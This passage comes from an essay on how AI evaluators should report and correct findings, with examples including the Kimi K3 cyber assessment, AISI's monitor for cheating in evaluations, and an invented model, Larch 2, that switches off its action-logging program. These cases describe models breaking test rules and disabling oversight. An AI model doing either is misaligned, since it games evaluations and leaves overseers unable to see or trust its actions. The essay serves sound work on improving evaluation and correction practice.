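McCaslin and colleagues also discuss developers that test a model only with its safeguards on. This makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

It is better to report results both with and without safeguards, partly because they go out of date at different times. Say a model completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks with its safeguards off and 2% with them on. A month later, somebody publishes a trick that defeats the safeguards. The 2% is now out of date, but the 60% still describes what the model can do. If the developer had published only the 2%, the correction would make it look as if the model had become far more capable.

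One drawback of publishing both results is that a headline writer will probably choose the 60%, even though the public can't yet get that performance. Some details could also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave out sensitive details and show them to an independent body, which can then make a public statement about them. The argument for publishing both results is stronger when anyone can download the model's weights, since users may be able to remove the safeguards.

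### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. The institutes compared it with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, and with the strongest closed models from US companies:

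| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | – |
| Full control of the target program, out of 41 ExploitBench tasks | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Completed attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into working attacks. All of its 41 flaws are in V8, a component of the Chrome browser.

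Much of the page is easy to revise. The institutes put "preliminary" in the title and explained that Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited them to a few tests. They gave the token limit for the simulated attack and listed ways it was easier than a real one, such as having no defenders. They also said they had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison is about what the models can do and not what the public can get from them. They were right to describe GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks "as of June 2026", because that stays true when a better model appears. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a full 21-page report, has a similar phrase, "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released".

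The summary at the top is weaker. Its main finding is that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the most recent leading models. "Significantly" could mean that the gap is large or that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and "most recent" will refer to different models by December. The summary also leaves out the one attack that Kimi K3 completed in ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed. But it is good evidence that the model can complete the attack, and later tests are unlikely to overturn that. The average of 17 steps could easily change with a larger token budget or better tools.

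The institutes also used the phrase "overall cyber capability" for an estimate that, for Kimi K3, came from ExploitBench alone. They explained this and drew a wider confidence interval, but the phrase was easy to misread. The day after the release, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave Kimi K3 an "overall score" of 32.2% in a subheading, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. "ExploitBench score" would have been just as short. TechInformed instead reported the completed attack, and mentioned both the deliberately vulnerable network and the access the evaluators had given the model.

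The page has no statement of what would change the conclusion, although the release of the weights was an obvious occasion for more tests. In a separate July post, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that it intended to test Kimi K3 on its usual cyber tasks once the weights were public. By 25 November, AISI had listed no such follow-up on its blog. It may have done the tests without publishing them, but someone who had read only the assessment would not have known to look for them. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* later found the model much more reliable over long tasks than the open-weight models the company had tested before, which agrees with the institutes' comparison with GLM-5.2.

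### Counts that can only go up

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the same week, is more specific about how its numbers could change. It describes the counts from its automated monitor as lower bounds, which is more useful than calling them "preliminary" because readers then know that any revision is likely to be upward. The original report would still be correct if AISI later found more cases.

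That holds only if the monitor's false alarms don't outnumber the real cases it misses. Suppose it flags 100 runs, 10 of them wrongly. If it misses 30 real cases, the true total is 120, and 100 is a lower bound. If it misses only 5, the true total is 95, and 100 is too high. AISI had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and had estimated how many real cases it missed, so the label "lower bound" is reasonable. Evaluators who use this label should publish both error rates so that readers can check it.

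AISI defined cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and added that the word did not necessarily imply intent to deceive. The disclaimer was sensible, since models often described such actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. However, most people think of cheating as deliberate and may see the word without its definition, whereas "broke the rules of the test" would need no disclaimer.

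The scope of the headline claim is less clear. The line under the title refers to cheating in "all of our capability evaluations", but the analysis covers only cyber tests. On AISI's blog index, the same line includes the word "cyber". The narrower version is accurate, but a reader who has seen both can't tell whether AISI corrected the line or wrote two versions.

AISI also made a claim that a single case could disprove. It wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated undetected in its published results. It checks transcripts by hand for cheating but acknowledged that its methods may work less well as models improve, so readers know why it can't guarantee the claim.

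### Rewriting an invented finding

Imagine that an evaluator tests a model called Larch 2 as an assistant that looks after a company's computers. The evaluator asks it to speed up a slow server, and in some runs the model switches off a program that records its actions. A weak headline would be "AI model turns off its monitoring to avoid being watched". It leaves out how often this happened and that the company was fictional, and it presents a guess about motive as a fact. A version that the evaluator could revise might look like this:

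> We asked Larch 2 (version of 3 March) to speed up a slow server at a fictional company. In 18 of 200 simulated runs, or 9% (95% confidence interval 6% to 14%), it switched off a program that logged its actions. The interval applies only to this task and does not allow for mistakes in our counting. The model had full control of the server and no instructions about the logging program. The developer's safeguards were on, and we have not tested the model without them. We do not yet know why the model switched the program off. The program was taking up 40% of the processor, so the model may have done so to speed up the server, to avoid leaving a record, or both. We are running the test 200 more times with a logging program that uses almost no processor time. If the model switches it off 12 times or more, speed was probably not the main reason. If it does so 4 times or fewer, speed probably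 was. A result in between would leave the question open. We will publish the result by 14 May, whatever it is.

The evidence for these choices varies. In the table, "tested" means that an experiment compared the choice with an alternative, "inferred" means that it follows from related experiments or real cases, and "untested" means that nobody seems to have studied it. None of the experiments used findings about AI models.

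| Choice | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range instead of a vague warning | Tested | Vague warnings reduced trust in the source more. The experiments did not measure whether a range makes a later correction work better |
| "Simulated" in the headline | Inferred | Headlines about Claude's blackmail test left this out, and many people see only the headline |
| The action first, without a motive | Inferred | In experiments with stories, people went on using a corrected claim more when it explained events |
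| Two possible explanations | Untested | No published experiment seems to have hedged a claim in words and then corrected it |
| Results that would change the conclusion | Untested | They stop the evaluator from choosing a convenient threshold afterwards |
| A date for the next result | Untested | Readers can tell when the evaluator is late |

The title and first paragraph matter most, since a journalist may use nothing else. They contain the count, the fictional setting and the statement that the cause is unknown. The rest is for people who will check the finding or act on it.

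This version may seem dull, and readers may ignore a dull warning, although exaggerated press releases about health research were not clearly more likely to get coverage. If the danger is urgent, the evaluator can add advice that doesn't depend on the cause. For example, a company that uses Larch 2 should stop it from switching off logs, whatever the cause.

### The correction notice

In May the new test is finished. The evaluator has also found a mistake in its first count.

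> **Correction, 12 May: Larch 2 probably switched off its logging program to speed up the server.** On 2 April we reported that Larch 2 had switched off a logging program in 18 of 200 simulated runs. We wrote that it might have been avoiding a record of its actions, and some news reports stated this as a fact. A new test makes that explanation much less likely. We replaced the logging program with one that used almost no processor time and changed nothing else, and the model switched it off in 1 of 200 runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3%). In April it was probably freeing up the processor. Our April count was also wrong, because the program had crashed on its own in 2 of the 18 runs. The correct figure is 16 of 200, or 8% (5% to 13%). The model did switch off the program without asking, and we still advise companies to prevent this. We have not tested the model with its safeguards off.

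The notice repeats the old claim and gives a different cause in its place, and experiments support doing both. The evaluator also put the new explanation in the title, because people who read only the title would learn nothing from "Update to our April report". This reason for changing the title is an inference from how much headlines leave out.

The explanation of the counting mistake probably won't change what anyone believes about Larch 2, but it belongs in the notice because another laboratory may be using the same software.

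The last paragraph, on what has not changed, is untested. Without it, some people would probably conclude that the whole finding was false. But a reader who sees that the advice is the same may think the correction doesn't matter. If the new test had produced 8 cases instead of 1, the title would have had to be something like "We still do not know why Larch 2 switched off its logging program". That title is less satisfying and would probably leave more people believing the story about avoiding detection, but the evaluator would have no better explanation.

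### Version records and earlier readers

A correction notice is for people who remember the claim. A version record is for those who want to know exactly what changed, perhaps months later. It can be short:

| Version | Date | Change | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 April | First release | – |
| 1.1 | 9 April | Fixed the name of the server software | None |
| 2.0 | 12 May | Replaced 18 runs with 16; added a second test | Speed is now the likelier reason |

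The last column lets readers tell a spelling correction from a weakened or withdrawn claim. The evaluator should also keep every version online at its own address, so that someone who cited version 1.0 can still show what it contained.

The Kimi K3 assessment has no such record, only a line at the bottom that reads "Released July 23, 2026, Updated August 12, 2026". The page's metadata show that NIST also modified it five and a half hours after publishing it. Both edits may have been trivial. The result of one success in ten, which TechInformed had quoted by 4 August, is still on the page. So is the ExploitBench score that Shen reported, though it is now rounded to 32%. But readers should not have to check old news stories to find out whether a government assessment has changed.

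On 13 August, the day after the update, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the US commerce secretary about CAISI. He quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and asked how the department would prevent such incidents. His footnotes link to the page's ordinary address, so anyone who follows them now gets the updated version. If the update had changed the sentence he quoted, the letter would appear to misquote its source, and he might never learn why.

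To help a correction reach people who saw the original finding, an evaluator can keep a list of the officials it briefed, the journalists who covered the finding and the researchers who cited it, and send them the correction directly. It should also post the correction wherever it announced the finding. Charts need a date and version number on the image itself, because people share them without the page. No experiment has tested these steps for AI findings. The case for them rests on evidence from medicine, where newspapers almost never reported it when later studies failed to confirm a finding they had covered.

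### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, with the results.

The section contains no explicit duty to correct a report that turns out to be wrong. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists this exception among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

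The exception is sensible, because otherwise a company could break the law by publishing an honest early result. It probably wouldn't protect a company that repeated the claim after learning it was false. The text is less clear about whether leaving an old report online counts as repeating it. The law is stricter about a large developer's safety framework, the document that describes how it manages such risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a company has to explain a material change to its plans for testing models, but not necessarily a change to the results.

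The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, comes much closer to a duty to correct. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing it is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their riskiest models, companies that sign must give the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold, which is close to the criterion that none of the three company reports met in 2025. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the model at its full capability.

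A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined, for example because the evaluation was inaccurate or testing methods have improved. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. This duty doesn't cover a wrong score that makes no difference to the justification.

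The company must send the AI Office the new version within five business days of a "confirmed" update, but an update is confirmed only when the company's own managers have approved it. Before that, the company only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". The public may see less than the AI Office does, since companies have to publish summaries of their reports and updates only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

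The code's rules for serious incidents separate events from explanations, much as the Larch 2 notice does. After a serious cybersecurity breach, a company has five days to report what happened, what harm it did and which model was involved. Root cause analysis can come later, but the company must record what it doesn't yet know. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

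Both sets of rules apply to developers, so neither requires independent evaluators such as METR or Palisade, or government bodies such as AISI, to correct their published findings.
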